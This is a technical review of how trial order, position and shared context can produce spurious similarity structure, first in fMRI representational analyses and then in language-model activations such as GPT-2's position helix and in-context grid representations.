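With white noise and no true responses, the inverse gives the covariance of the estimates. The correlation is −1/√(1.5 × 2), or −0.58, between A and B, and 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, between A and C. Neighbours get opposite errors because the regression divides the signal they share between them. If noise pushes the estimate for A too high, the estimate for B tends to be too low. The errors for A and C both tend to be opposite to B's, so A and C look alike.

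Some researchers avoid the regression by averaging the raw scans taken about six seconds after each trial. This removes the overlap between the columns of X, but slow noise still affects the result. Suppose the noise at one trial correlates 0.6 with the noise at the next trial and 0.36 with that at the one after. The averages for A, B and C then have the same correlations. In a PCA plot, the first component orders the conditions A, B, C, and the second separates B from the other two. This is the arch produced by an exponential similarity kernel, with time as the sweep variable.

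Averaging raw scans also causes carry-over between trials, which doesn't depend on noise. If half of the response to A remains when the response to B peaks, the average for B is B + 0.5A, and the average for C is C + 0.5B. The averages for neighbouring conditions are then similar even if the true patterns are equally strong and unrelated. Cai, Schuck and colleagues had already included this effect in the covariance formula for raw averages in *A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis* (2016). Ridge regression, which reduces noise by keeping the estimates small, also attributes part of one trial's response to its neighbours.

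| Cause, with no true similarity between conditions | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with overlapping responses, white noise only | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| Raw averages, slow noise only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Raw averages, carry-over only | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |

Trial order therefore doesn't always make neighbours look similar. Its effect depends on how the researcher estimates the patterns, and several of these effects can combine in a real experiment.

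### Similarity structure from noise

Cai and colleagues started with fMRI data from 24 people doing a decision task with 16 conditions. Participants saw overlaid images of a face and a house and made judgments about one of them. Each condition could be followed only by certain others, and these transitions divided the conditions into three groups. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, a standard similarity analysis produced a very regular plot in which the three groups were clearly separate. This result could easily be taken as evidence that the region represents the structure of the task.

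Cai and colleagues then replaced the brain data with white noise and ran the same regression with the same trial timing. The similarity table and the plot looked much the same. The similarities between different conditions in the noise explained 84% (± 12) of the variance in those from the brain data. White noise has no correlation over time, so the structure could only have come from the overlap between the columns of X.

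They also tested raw averages on scans of people resting without a task. They pretended that these people had gone through the 16 conditions and averaged the scans six seconds after each imaginary trial. These averages also showed a similarity structure, though a different one. To check whether the formula explained it, they calculated the bias from the imaginary timing and from noise correlations measured in three other participants. The predicted bias explained 51% (± 18) of the variance in the similarities.

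A region that really represented the transitions between conditions could produce a table much like the bias. The table is therefore weak evidence either way, and the 84% doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex lacks a representation of the task. Cai and colleagues say that the bias doesn't necessarily call all earlier results into question. The bias matters most when the signal is weak compared with the noise, which is common in studies of higher cognition. In those studies, the response to a task often peaks at 0.1% to 0.5% of the total fMRI signal, while the noise is a few percent.

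Scanning more people doesn't remove the bias if they all go through similar sequences, because averaging over participants reduces random variation in the table but not the bias they share. Cai and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because they first used similarity analysis in studies of vision. Those studies showed each picture many times in a well-shuffled order, so the bias mostly affected the similarity of a condition with itself, which researchers usually ignore.

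### Comparing separate runs

An fMRI session usually consists of several runs, with the scanner stopping in between. Researchers can therefore compare the pattern for A in one run with the pattern for B in another. If the noise in the two runs is independent, the products of the noise terms average to zero, and the bias term disappears from the covariance. *Re-expression of CA1 and entorhinal activity patterns preserves temporal context memory* compares repeated views of the same picture only across runs, to avoid contamination from slow scanner signals.

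Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, tested the remedy on simulated noise. They generated data for four conditions with no true differences, and gave neighbouring conditions a noise correlation of 0.15, as a fixed trial order might. They then compared a theory that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 against one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. With ordinary distances, the theory that grouped neighbours won in about 77% of the simulations. With cross-run distances, each theory won half the time, as it should when the data contain only noise.

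Cross-run distances have greater random variation because the calculation leaves out every product of a run with itself. With M runs, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two runs and rises by only 14% with eight. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data in which one of the two theories was true, ordinary distances identified it about 65% of the time. Cross-run distances did worse with two runs but better with more.

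Cross-run correlations also come out too small, because noise still inflates the standard deviations that the formula divides by. When the signal is weak, a condition can appear more similar to a different condition than to itself.

Cross-run comparison removes an error only if it varies independently from run to run. In Diedrichsen and colleagues' simulation, the neighbouring conditions were the same throughout, but the noise was new in each run, so the method worked. When every run uses the same order, however, carry-over repeats. If the raw average for B is B + 0.5A in both runs, multiplying the average for A in one run by the average for B in the other still includes a 0.5 A·A term, which doesn't average to zero.

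In the example, the true squared distance between any two conditions is 2. With carry-over, the cross-run estimates are 1.25 for A and B, 1.5 for B and C, and 2.25 for A and C. More runs make these estimates more precise without correcting them. A researcher would find a stable geometry in which B lies between A and C, and the agreement between runs would seem to confirm it.

A regression with the correct response shape can separate overlapping blood responses, even when the order is fixed. But the shape varies between people and between brain regions, and if the assumed shape is wrong, part of the response to A can remain in the estimate for B. Carry-over can also happen in the brain itself, for example if participants are still thinking about A when B appears. Regression can't remove this, because the activity occurs during B. A language model that returns the same activations every time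 has no random noise, but it can have carry-over, since attention lets a token's activation depend on earlier items in the prompt.

### Estimating the similarities directly

Cai and colleagues propose Bayesian representational similarity analysis, which searches for the covariance U that makes the raw scans most probable. For each candidate U, it averages the probability of the scans over all the patterns β that U allows, instead of relying on a single estimate of β. The calculation includes a separate model of the slow noise in each voxel and also accounts for fluctuations that many voxels share.

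The researchers tested the Bayesian method by adding artificial responses with a known similarity structure to resting-state scans. Only about 4% of the voxels in the chosen region responded. At the weakest signal level, the similarity table from the standard method had a correlation of −0.06 with the true one, about what the bias alone would give. The Bayesian method recovered more of the true structure when the signal was weak. At the strongest signal levels, cross-run comparison did better if the researchers first corrected for noise shared between voxels.

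Some bias remains in the Bayesian estimates. In a further simulation, Cai and colleagues averaged these estimates over as many as 1,200 artificial participants, but the average stopped getting closer to the true structure before matching it. At the weakest signal in that test, the average looked more like the bias as participants were added.

They therefore recommend checking whether the fitted model predicts a new run better than a model with no task responses. In simulations, this check rejected every result where the new run contained no task signal. It also rejected nearly all results with very weak signals, including some where the true structure was visible, so failing it isn't evidence that a region has no structure. The Bayesian method also relies on the assumed response shape, and it can't remove carry-over in the brain itself.

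Cai and colleagues warn that subtracting a fitted curve for how similarity depends on the time between trials can remove true similarities. The distance correction for gene maps has the same weakness.

### Changing the order

Cai and colleagues' first recommendation is to balance the trial order and measure each condition more times. Shuffling approximates a crossed design, in which every condition follows every other condition equally often. All pairs of conditions then have about the same overlap, so the bias affects them about equally.

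When each condition occurs only a few times, a single shuffle will leave some conditions following each other more often than others by chance. This imbalance doesn't average out if every run or participant gets the same sequence, so Cai and colleagues advise using different sequences across runs and participants.

The new sequences also have to change which conditions are neighbours. In the example with A, B and C, reversing the order in every second run keeps the same neighbours. Comparing a forward run with a reversed one gives squared distances of 1 for both neighbouring pairs and 1.75 for A and C, so B still lies in the middle. If all six orders are used equally often, the carry-over affects every pair equally, and the three distances are equal on average.

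Researchers can't shuffle the trials in many experiments, because learning and step-by-step decisions depend on a particular order. They can sometimes measure the patterns in a separate task instead. In *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus*, participants learned about objects in a virtual town. Before and after the learning, the researchers measured the brain's response to pictures of each object, shown in a random order. They used the same order and timing in both sessions and analysed only the change in similarity. An effect of picture order cancels out if it is equally strong in both sessions. But this bias grows with noise, so some of it could remain if, for example, participants move more in the second session.

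*Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation* also separates learning from measurement. Participants learned sequences of objects, some of which overlapped. The researchers measured the similarity between the brain's responses to objects from overlapping sequences and from distinct ones. They showed the objects being compared in separate scans, so that closeness in time couldn't make the responses similar.

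Scanning in separate runs can introduce another time effect. *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning* examines experiments in which people see an image before and after a cue that helps them recognise it, so the order of the stages is fixed. Giving each stage its own run lets the researcher shuffle the images within it, but leaves a long delay between two views of the same image. Attention and the scanner can both drift during that delay, and this drift can look like an effect of learning.

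## Token positions in a text

Researchers cannot shuffle the tokens of a text, as they often can the trials in a brain scan, without producing a different text. When they plot a language model's activations at successive tokens, the points often lie on a smooth curve, for two common reasons. First, the model may encode each token's position, in which case the curve reflects a quantity that the network represents. Second, neighbouring tokens have nearly the same text before them, so a model that draws on this shared prefix will produce similar activations for them even if it does not encode position.

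### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the vector for the token at that position. The smallest version has 1,024 of these position embeddings, each with 768 numbers. They are model weights and don't depend on the input text, so a shared prefix can't explain their shape.

Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the positional embeddings and found that three components account for about 90% of the variance. In those three dimensions, the positions form a helix. The shape was clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models, some trained by OpenAI and some at Stanford. Yedidia left out position 0, an outlier that always holds the same marker. In OpenAI's models, the next hundred or so positions also strayed from the helix.

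The 90% is not remarkable, because a long random walk has about 83% of its variance in three components. The winding is more informative. Fading similarity alone would make the curve bend a few times over the whole sweep without going round and round. A helix has the coordinates (cos ωt, sin ωt, ct), and the dot product of positions s and t is

cos(ω(s − t)) + c²st.

The first term rises again after every full turn, and the similarities between GPT-2's position embeddings oscillate in this way. Other models with learned position embeddings vary. In the OPT family, for example, the 350-million-parameter model has a similar oscillation, but the larger ones don't.

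Yedidia couldn't explain why training produces a helix. One reader suggested that a helix lets the model attend to tokens a fixed distance back by applying the same rotation at every position. A straight line would also let the model attend a fixed distance back, but its vectors would have to become very long, and GPT-2 rescales its vectors before each layer processes them. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of the position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

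The helix gives every position its own point, but GPT-2 seems to need only a rough location, at least for the text tested. In one experiment, replacing each group of ten consecutive position embeddings with their average left the output almost unchanged, and performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. The model can still work out the order of nearby tokens because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

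In later layers, activations also depend on the text. One way to separate the two influences is to run many texts through the model and write the activation for text c at position t as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + r(c, t).

Here μ is the average activation over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average at position t minus μ, ctx(c) is the average for text c minus μ, and r is the remainder. Statisticians use the same decomposition in two-way analysis of variance. In GPT-2, pos(t) traces a smooth spiral. Since pos(t) is a class mean with position as the label, shifted by a constant, it can also reflect the content of the particular texts used when their number is limited.

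### Rotary position encoding

Most current models have no position embeddings to plot, although Gibson says that similar vectors may emerge in their activations. These models use rotary encoding, which acts inside each attention head (the component that moves information between tokens) and adds nothing directly to the residual stream. The head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another to set how strongly the first token attends to the second. Rotary encoding rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens.

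If a prompt repeats a single token, a model with rotary encoding produces the same activations at every position, so there is no curve. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, and rotary encoding affects the weights but not the values. When the tokens are identical, so are their values, and the average is the same whatever the weights are. This holds in each layer in turn. GPT-2, which uses learned position embeddings, still produces a helix in its later layers for the same prompt, and the helix is almost the same for any repeated token. It lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the position embeddings but has a different shape, so a probe fitted to one can misread the other.

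For a rotary model to register position in such a prompt, at least one token has to differ from the rest. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over t tokens, of which the first is the marker with value m and the others all have value v. Its output is then

v + (m − v)/t.

The output moves from m towards v along a straight line, covering half the distance by position 2 and 90% by position 10. Later layers can bend this line or spread its points out. The signal measures position and is the same in every text, but it distinguishes early tokens far better than late ones. Its strength in a particular model has to be measured, because many heads attend mostly to a few tokens.

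### Labels that rise with position

When a model encodes position, any label that rises through a text will appear to be encoded too. Suppose a researcher studies written solutions to maths problems and labels each token with the fraction of the solution completed so far. If the solutions are all 300 tokens long, this "progress" label is just position in different units. If their lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 400 tokens, position accounts for about 87% of the variation in progress, and if they are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 tokens, it accounts for 53%. A probe could therefore predict progress quite well from a model that represents only position, and the class means for progress would lie on an orderly curve.

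A "confidence" label is also confounded with position if the model's confidence in its answer usually rises as it writes. A better test compares tokens at the same position from problems where the model became confident early and problems where its confidence was still low. Subtracting the average activation at each position is less reliable, because it also removes any progress or confidence signal that correlates with position.

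Researchers can mistake one positional quantity for another. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which usually rises with token position. They first probed for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and report that they made little progress.

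### What a shared prefix does on its own

A position curve can also appear when the model has no position variable at all. Suppose an attention head averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, and these vectors x₁, x₂, … are independent, with mean zero and variance 1 in each coordinate. The average at position t is

A(t) = (x₁ + … + x_t)/t.

Take two positions, with s smaller than t. The averages A(s) and A(t) have s token vectors in common. Each shared vector has weight 1/s in the first average and 1/t in the second, so the covariance in each coordinate is s · (1/s) · (1/t) = 1/t. The variances are 1/s and 1/t. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives the correlation:

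corr(A(s), A(t)) = √(s/t).

The correlation depends only on the ratio of the two positions:

| Positions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 500 and 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 990 and 1,000 | 0.99 |

The correlation √(s/t) equals e^(−(ln t − ln s)/2), so it is an exponential similarity kernel with the logarithm of position as the sweep variable. Its reach is 2 in natural log units, so the correlation falls to 37% when the position grows by a factor of about 7.4.

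If the researcher rescales the averages to equal length and samples positions evenly in log position, PCA returns exact waves, apart from the constant that centring adds to some of them. For the eleven positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, every neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.71, and the first component's scores are in the proportions −0.89, −1.00, −0.94, −0.73, −0.40, 0, 0.40, 0.73, 0.94, 1.00, 0.89. These scores move back slightly towards zero at both ends, so position 1,024 lies closer to the middle than position 512 does. The second component is an arch that turns at position 32. The two components together hold 58% of the variance, compared with 20% for eleven unstructured points.

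Researchers more often include every position, or every tenth one. Half of the sampled points then come from the second half of the text, where all the correlations are at least 0.71. The components still oscillate, but quickly near the beginning and more and more slowly towards the end, which stretches the curve.

Without rescaling, the early positions dominate the plot. The expected squared distance between A(s) and A(t) is 1/s − 1/t per coordinate, so the running average behaves like a random walk with 1/t in place of time. Half the squared distance between positions 1 and 1,000 comes from the step between positions 1 and 2. Leaving out the first few tokens can therefore change the plot a lot.

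Averaging over many texts doesn't remove the prefix curve if the activations have no other structure across positions. With C independent texts, the variance of the class mean at each position shrinks by a factor of C, but the correlations between positions stay the same, and uniform rescaling doesn't change the shape of the PCA curve. A position code that is the same in every text doesn't shrink, so it should dominate if the researcher averages enough texts.

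A more direct test divides the texts into two groups and takes dot products between activations at position s in one group and position t in the other. If the prefixes are independent, their contribution to these dot products averages to zero, as independent noise does between scanner runs, and the contribution of a shared position code remains. But if all the prompts begin with the same instructions, the effect of those instructions also remains, just as carry-over repeats when every scanner run has the same trial order.

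Actual heads only approximate this calculation. Some heads in GPT-2's early layers attend fairly evenly to everything before them, but others concentrate on recent tokens. A head that averages only the last w tokens gives a correlation of 1 − d/w for positions d tokens apart, and zero beyond w, so similarity fades with ordinary token distance. If w is 20 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the correlations extend too short a distance to produce a clear arch, as in a random walk strongly pulled towards a fixed point. The token vectors in real text also aren't independent, because a passage usually stays on one subject for a while. This keeps activations similar over longer distances than the formula predicts.

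### Trajectories during reasoning

Some researchers treat the activations at successive tokens as a path and study its shape to learn how a model reasons. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave general-knowledge questions to models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. They recorded the last token's activation in every layer at each step of the answer and computed two quantities for each layer.

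Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the points vary in locally. The calculation finds the 20 nearest neighbours of each activation, derives a dimension from the distances among them, and averages the results. The estimate fell from layer to layer and often ended below ten, in spaces with up to thousands of dimensions. Information volume measures how widely the points spread. If z_t is the activation at step t after subtracting the mean, d is the number of dimensions and T the number of steps, the volume is

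V = ½ log det(I + (d/T) Σ z_t z_tᵀ).

Ma and colleagues conclude that reasoning forms low-dimensional manifolds. They combine the two quantities with the intrinsic dimension of the model's vocabulary embeddings into a "reasoning health" score. The score's rank correlation with model results exceeded 0.9 on every standard benchmark they tried.

To rule out superficial explanations, they randomly shuffled the token order within each trajectory and recomputed both quantities. They also tried weakly structured prompts and shortened trajectories. They report, without giving figures, that these controls did not reproduce the stable, compact manifolds.

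However, neither quantity depends on the order of the activations. An activation's nearest neighbours are the closest points in space, whenever they occurred, and the terms in the formula for V have the same sum in any order. Shuffling recorded activations must therefore leave the dimension and volume unchanged, apart from rounding. Their definition of a trajectory as an ordered sequence of activations suggests that they shuffled the recorded activations. If so, the control had to reproduce the original values, and any difference must have another cause. Shuffling the tokens of the text and running the model again would be a different experiment, because the activations themselves would change.

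The vocabulary dimension doesn't depend on the order of tokens in the answer either, so the health score describes the set of points but not the path through them. Its correlation with benchmark results may still be useful, but it isn't evidence about how reasoning develops from token to token.

Low dimension is also weaker evidence than it seems. The vocabulary embeddings have a dimension close to the maximum, but they belong to thousands of different tokens, while the activations in a trajectory come from one continuous text. In a random walk, the squared distance between two positions equals the number of steps between them, so the number of positions within a distance r grows with r², as it does for points on a flat sheet. An ideal neighbour-based estimate would therefore be about 2, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weakly structured prompts are a better control than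 the shuffle because they can change the result, but they also change what the model writes.

The angle between one step of the trajectory and the next does depend on order. In a shuffled set of points, two successive steps share the middle point, so the cosine of the angle between them averages about −0.5, which corresponds to 120 degrees. In a random walk or the running average A(t), successive steps are at right angles on average. Both would differ clearly from the shuffled version even if no reasoning were involved. So even with a suitable measure, shuffling the recorded activations only tests whether neighbouring activations are related.

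Shuffling the tokens before the model reads them is more informative. Running averages of shuffled tokens at positions s < t still have a correlation of √(s/t), so a curve that remains after shuffling doesn't depend on coherent text. If the curve disappears, it depends on something in the word order, though that could be grammar or subject matter as easily as reasoning.

### Order of mention

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a different positional quantity affects what models answer. The prompts contain short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of the people. Zhou always recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. All questions about a list come after the complete list, so differences between their activations can't come from the number of facts before the question.

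Zhou tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which use rotary encoding. He rotated the names and foods so that each appeared in every place in the list. At one chosen layer per model, he averaged the activations separately for questions about the first, second, third and fourth facts. For lists with new names and foods, these averages explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. Averages by person explained none of it, but the names differed between lists, so he also checked lists that used the same four names throughout. In those lists, the person named in the question explained at most 10 percentage points of variation beyond what the order of facts explained.

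In a uniform list, the order of the facts coincides with several other quantities, and Zhou separated them one by one:

- **Order of names.** In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The activations were closer to the average for the order of the fact in 96% to 99% of such cases.
- **Token distance.** Zhou lengthened some facts and inserted filler text, so that a fact's order no longer determined its distance from the question. Averages by order still explained 26% to 52% of the variation. Averages by distance explained 2% in Qwen and did worse than no prediction at all in Gemma and Llama.
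- **Distance from the end of the list.** He cut eight-fact lists short after two to seven facts. The directions for the earlier facts barely changed, and the gaps between them depended on their order from the beginning.

In lists of eight facts, the distance between consecutive averages shrinks along the list. The first two components account for 58% of the variance in Qwen, 84% in Gemma and 77% in Llama, compared with 29% for eight unstructured means. The last distance is 0.44, 0.13 and 0.25 times the first, respectively. A running average over eight independent facts would give 0.19, so the spacing alone looks much like a prefix effect. But the directions of a running average depend on the particular facts, while Zhou's directions were nearly the same for separate sets of names and foods.

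Zhou tested whether those shared directions affect the model's answers. He calculated the average change in activation between, for example, questions about the first fact and questions about the second, then added it once to the activation for a question about the first fact in a new list. The edit succeeded if the model answered with the second food in the new list, a food that had not appeared in the lists used for the calculation. It succeeded in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama, while random changes of the same length succeeded in at most 0.01%. When facts had different lengths, the edited answers followed the order of the facts much more often than token distance.

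This is good evidence that the models use order of mention to find a fact, at least in short lists. The evidence is strongest for Qwen. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the success rate fell to 45% in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. The intervention also works only in certain layers. In Gemma, the success rate fell from 44% to zero from one layer to the next, as the activations began to carry the answer itself.

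The same contrast can represent different things at different stages of training. Using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, Zhou measured how activations changed between questions about two people, in lists that mentioned them in opposite orders. The change should point the same way for both lists if the activations represent the people, and opposite ways if they represent order of mention. The cosine between the two changes was 0.98 after 5 billion training tokens and −0.61 after 42 billion, when the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

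## Word grids learned from a random walk in the prompt

A prompt can also arrange a model's representations of words that have no natural order. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk over the grid, stepping each time to a word directly beside, above or below the current one. The prompt was only the list of words in the order visited. After enough of this list, Llama-3.1-8B's class means for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid in the first two principal components, with neighbouring words next to each other.

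The words were arranged on the grid at random, so the model must have learned the arrangement from the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the model builds a map of the grid and uses it to predict the next word, or copies word pairs it has already seen. If it copies, the grid in the plot could be a by-product.

### The case for a learned map

Park and colleagues tracked two quantities as the walk got longer. One was accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to words the walk could reach next. The other was the Dirichlet energy of the class means h,

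E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar class means. It fell to a minimum as the walk went on, and accuracy began to climb steeply shortly afterwards. Park and colleagues took this order of events as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. They describe an "emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well" on the task.

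They also suggest that the model implicitly searches for low energy. In support, they prove that the principal components of the class means are the patterns that vary most slowly over the graph, if the class means have the lowest possible energy without collapsing into a single point. For a ring of words, these patterns are a sine and a cosine wave, which PCA also returns whenever similarity fades with distance around a ring. The theorem explains why the plot looks like the graph, but not why neighbouring words became similar.

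The words' ordinary meanings can remain visible in the activations. When Park and colleagues put the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual weekly circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict valid next days on the new ring.

Park and colleagues considered copying as an alternative and rejected it. They assumed that a copying model gives a correct answer as soon as it has seen the current word before. After l random draws from n words, the chance of this is

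1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

They also tried a version that requires two earlier sightings. Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then much faster. However, both curves assume a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples. With 16 words, the first curve reaches 96% after 50 draws, while Llama needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 90% accuracy. A copying mechanism that becomes reliable only after many repetitions would also lag behind the curves. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which repeats the grid task with other models, treats its copying baselines only as a guide to when copying becomes possible.

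### Induction circuits

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that the model doesn't need a map. Language models have a well-known mechanism for repeating word pairs, the induction circuit, which combines two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about the earlier token into the later token's residual stream. An induction head attends to tokens that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

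Suppose the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" and later returns to "apple". The previous-token head has already added a trace of "apple" to the activation at "bird". The induction head uses this trace to find "bird", and the model raises the probability of "bird" as the next word. The copied word is always a valid step, because the walk only moves between neighbours. If "house" has also followed "apple", the model can divide the probability between the two.

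To test this, Arditi reproduced the grid experiment in Llama-3.1-8B with walks of 1,400 tokens. He took activations after layer 26 of 32 and calculated the class means from the last 200 positions. To identify the heads, he ran the model on random 32-token sequences that each appeared twice in a row, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended in each of the two ways. He then set the outputs of the top heads to zero during the grid task.

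| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | broken |

Removing 32 random heads from outside these two groups lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. Removing just the top four induction heads lowered it to about 0.60, and removing just the top two previous-token heads lowered it below 0.60.

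Removing the top induction heads cut accuracy by more than half but did not destroy the grid, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions, though it could still contribute to them. Removing the previous-token heads breaks the grid, but it also removes the traces that the induction heads depend on, so either loss could explain the lower accuracy. None of Arditi's conditions removed the grid while leaving the induction circuits working.

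Copying pairs is enough to solve the grid task, and Arditi limits his claim to that setting. Induction heads also matter in some harder tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial hierarchical sequences, removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. The performance of a model with 3 billion parameters fell sharply but stayed above chance.

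### Mixing neighbours on a ring

The previous-token heads could also produce the grid. Each activation for "apple" contains a trace of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour of "apple". The class mean over many occurrences is therefore "apple" plus an average of its neighbours. This makes the class means of neighbouring words resemble each other, much as carry-over between trials makes successive conditions look similar in brain imaging.

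Arditi demonstrated this with 16 random vectors, one for each place on the grid. A PCA plot of the original vectors showed no structure, but a clear grid appeared after he added to each vector the average of its neighbours.

On a ring, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take ten words with vectors e₁ to e₁₀, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and mix each one with its two neighbours:

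mᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁).

A mixed vector has a dot product of 1.5 with itself, 1 with a neighbour's mixed vector, 0.25 with that of a word two steps away, and 0 with any other. Because these values depend only on distance around the ring, the principal components are waves. Averaging the two neighbours multiplies a wave that completes k cycles around the ring by cos(2πk/10), so the whole mixing step multiplies the wave by 1 + cos(2πk/10) and its variance by the square of that factor.

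| Cycles around the ring | Factor | Variance per component | Components | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.27 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.71 | 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2 | under 1% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The one-cycle sine and cosine components place the ten words on a circle in the right order and together account for 60% of the variance. Without mixing, any two components would account for 22%, the baseline for ten unstructured points.

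As with the five overlapping stimuli, the plot puts words on opposite sides of the ring furthest apart, even though the vectors for all words more than two steps apart are equally distant from each other. Park and colleagues report that "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but at opposite ends of the ring around layer 26. Mixing between neighbours could put them there even if the model doesn't represent the two words as opposites.

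Mixing also lowers the energy. The ten neighbouring pairs account for 22% of the summed squared distances between all pairs before mixing and 9% afterwards. Low energy and a ring-shaped plot therefore reflect the same similarities, and low energy is not evidence for a learned map over mixing.

For their ring, Park and colleagues gave the model random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a random walk. The second word of each pair follows a neighbour, but the first follows whichever word ended the previous pair. This halves the neighbours' contribution to each class mean and adds an average of all ten words, which centring removes. The first two components then hold 44% of the variance, so mixing could still explain a visible ring.

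The calculation assumes that a head adds the previous word's vector unchanged. Arditi points out that this is a significant simplification, because a real head first transforms the vector and can pass on only a small part of it. If the head moved the previous word's vector into entirely new directions, neighbouring words would no longer overlap, but words two steps apart would, because they share a neighbour. The ring would then not appear in the right order.

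Individual activations suggest that the model keeps at least some of the original directions. Arditi plotted the last 200 activations in the plane of the class means. When "math" came after "plane" or "egg", its activation tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word. The other word pairs behaved similarly.

### Why the grid appears late

Arditi also notes that his example mixes fixed vectors only once, while the model's many heads and layers keep transforming the residual stream. The most serious difficulty is timing. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, so if they alone produced the grid, it should appear early, but it becomes clear only after many tokens.

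A lack of examples is unlikely to explain the delay. Park and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 tokens of 16 walks, each starting from a different word. That gives about 50 activations per word even near the beginning, enough to include most neighbours several times. Either the neighbours must contribute more to each activation as the walk continues, or other differences between the words must shrink.

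Arditi sees a possible answer in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) by Yang, Tanaka and Hu, two of whom also worked on the original grid study. Their theory replaces the previous-token head with heads that spread their attention over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours. At position k in the walk, the activation for a word differs from a fixed vector for that word by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so the walk must be long before the activations settle. Each layer then averages neighbours that earlier layers have already averaged, so slow patterns dominate more with each layer. In the ring example, a second round of mixing would raise the share of the first two components from 60% to 77%.

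Yang and colleagues assume this pattern of attention without explaining how it arises. They report that their assumption accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. It doesn't describe previous-token heads, which attend to only one neighbour at a time. Induction heads fit it better, yet the grid remained when Arditi removed the 32 strongest. If the theory is right, other heads must do much of the averaging.

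### Changing or removing the grid

Park and colleagues ran a preliminary causal intervention. In 1,000 prompts, they changed the first two coordinates of the last word's activation to match another word's class mean. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three coordinates raised the figure to 68%. They conclude that the components play some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

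Copying could explain this result. Sixteen separate points in a plane identify 16 words, whether or not their arrangement means anything. If an activation for "apple" receives the coordinates of "sand", an induction head may retrieve the words that followed "sand".

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the grid and then removed it from the activations. He collected the leading components from ten walks with the same words in the same places, and found three directions that captured most of what they shared. Deleting these directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these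 heads contribute to the task.

The 20-percentage-point drop shows that the model uses something in those directions, but random directions are a weak comparison. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of the variance, while Ransome chose the original three because the word averages vary most along them. Deleting the original three makes the words harder to tell apart, which would also disrupt an induction head that has to find earlier occurrences of the same word. A stricter test would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but don't reflect the grid.

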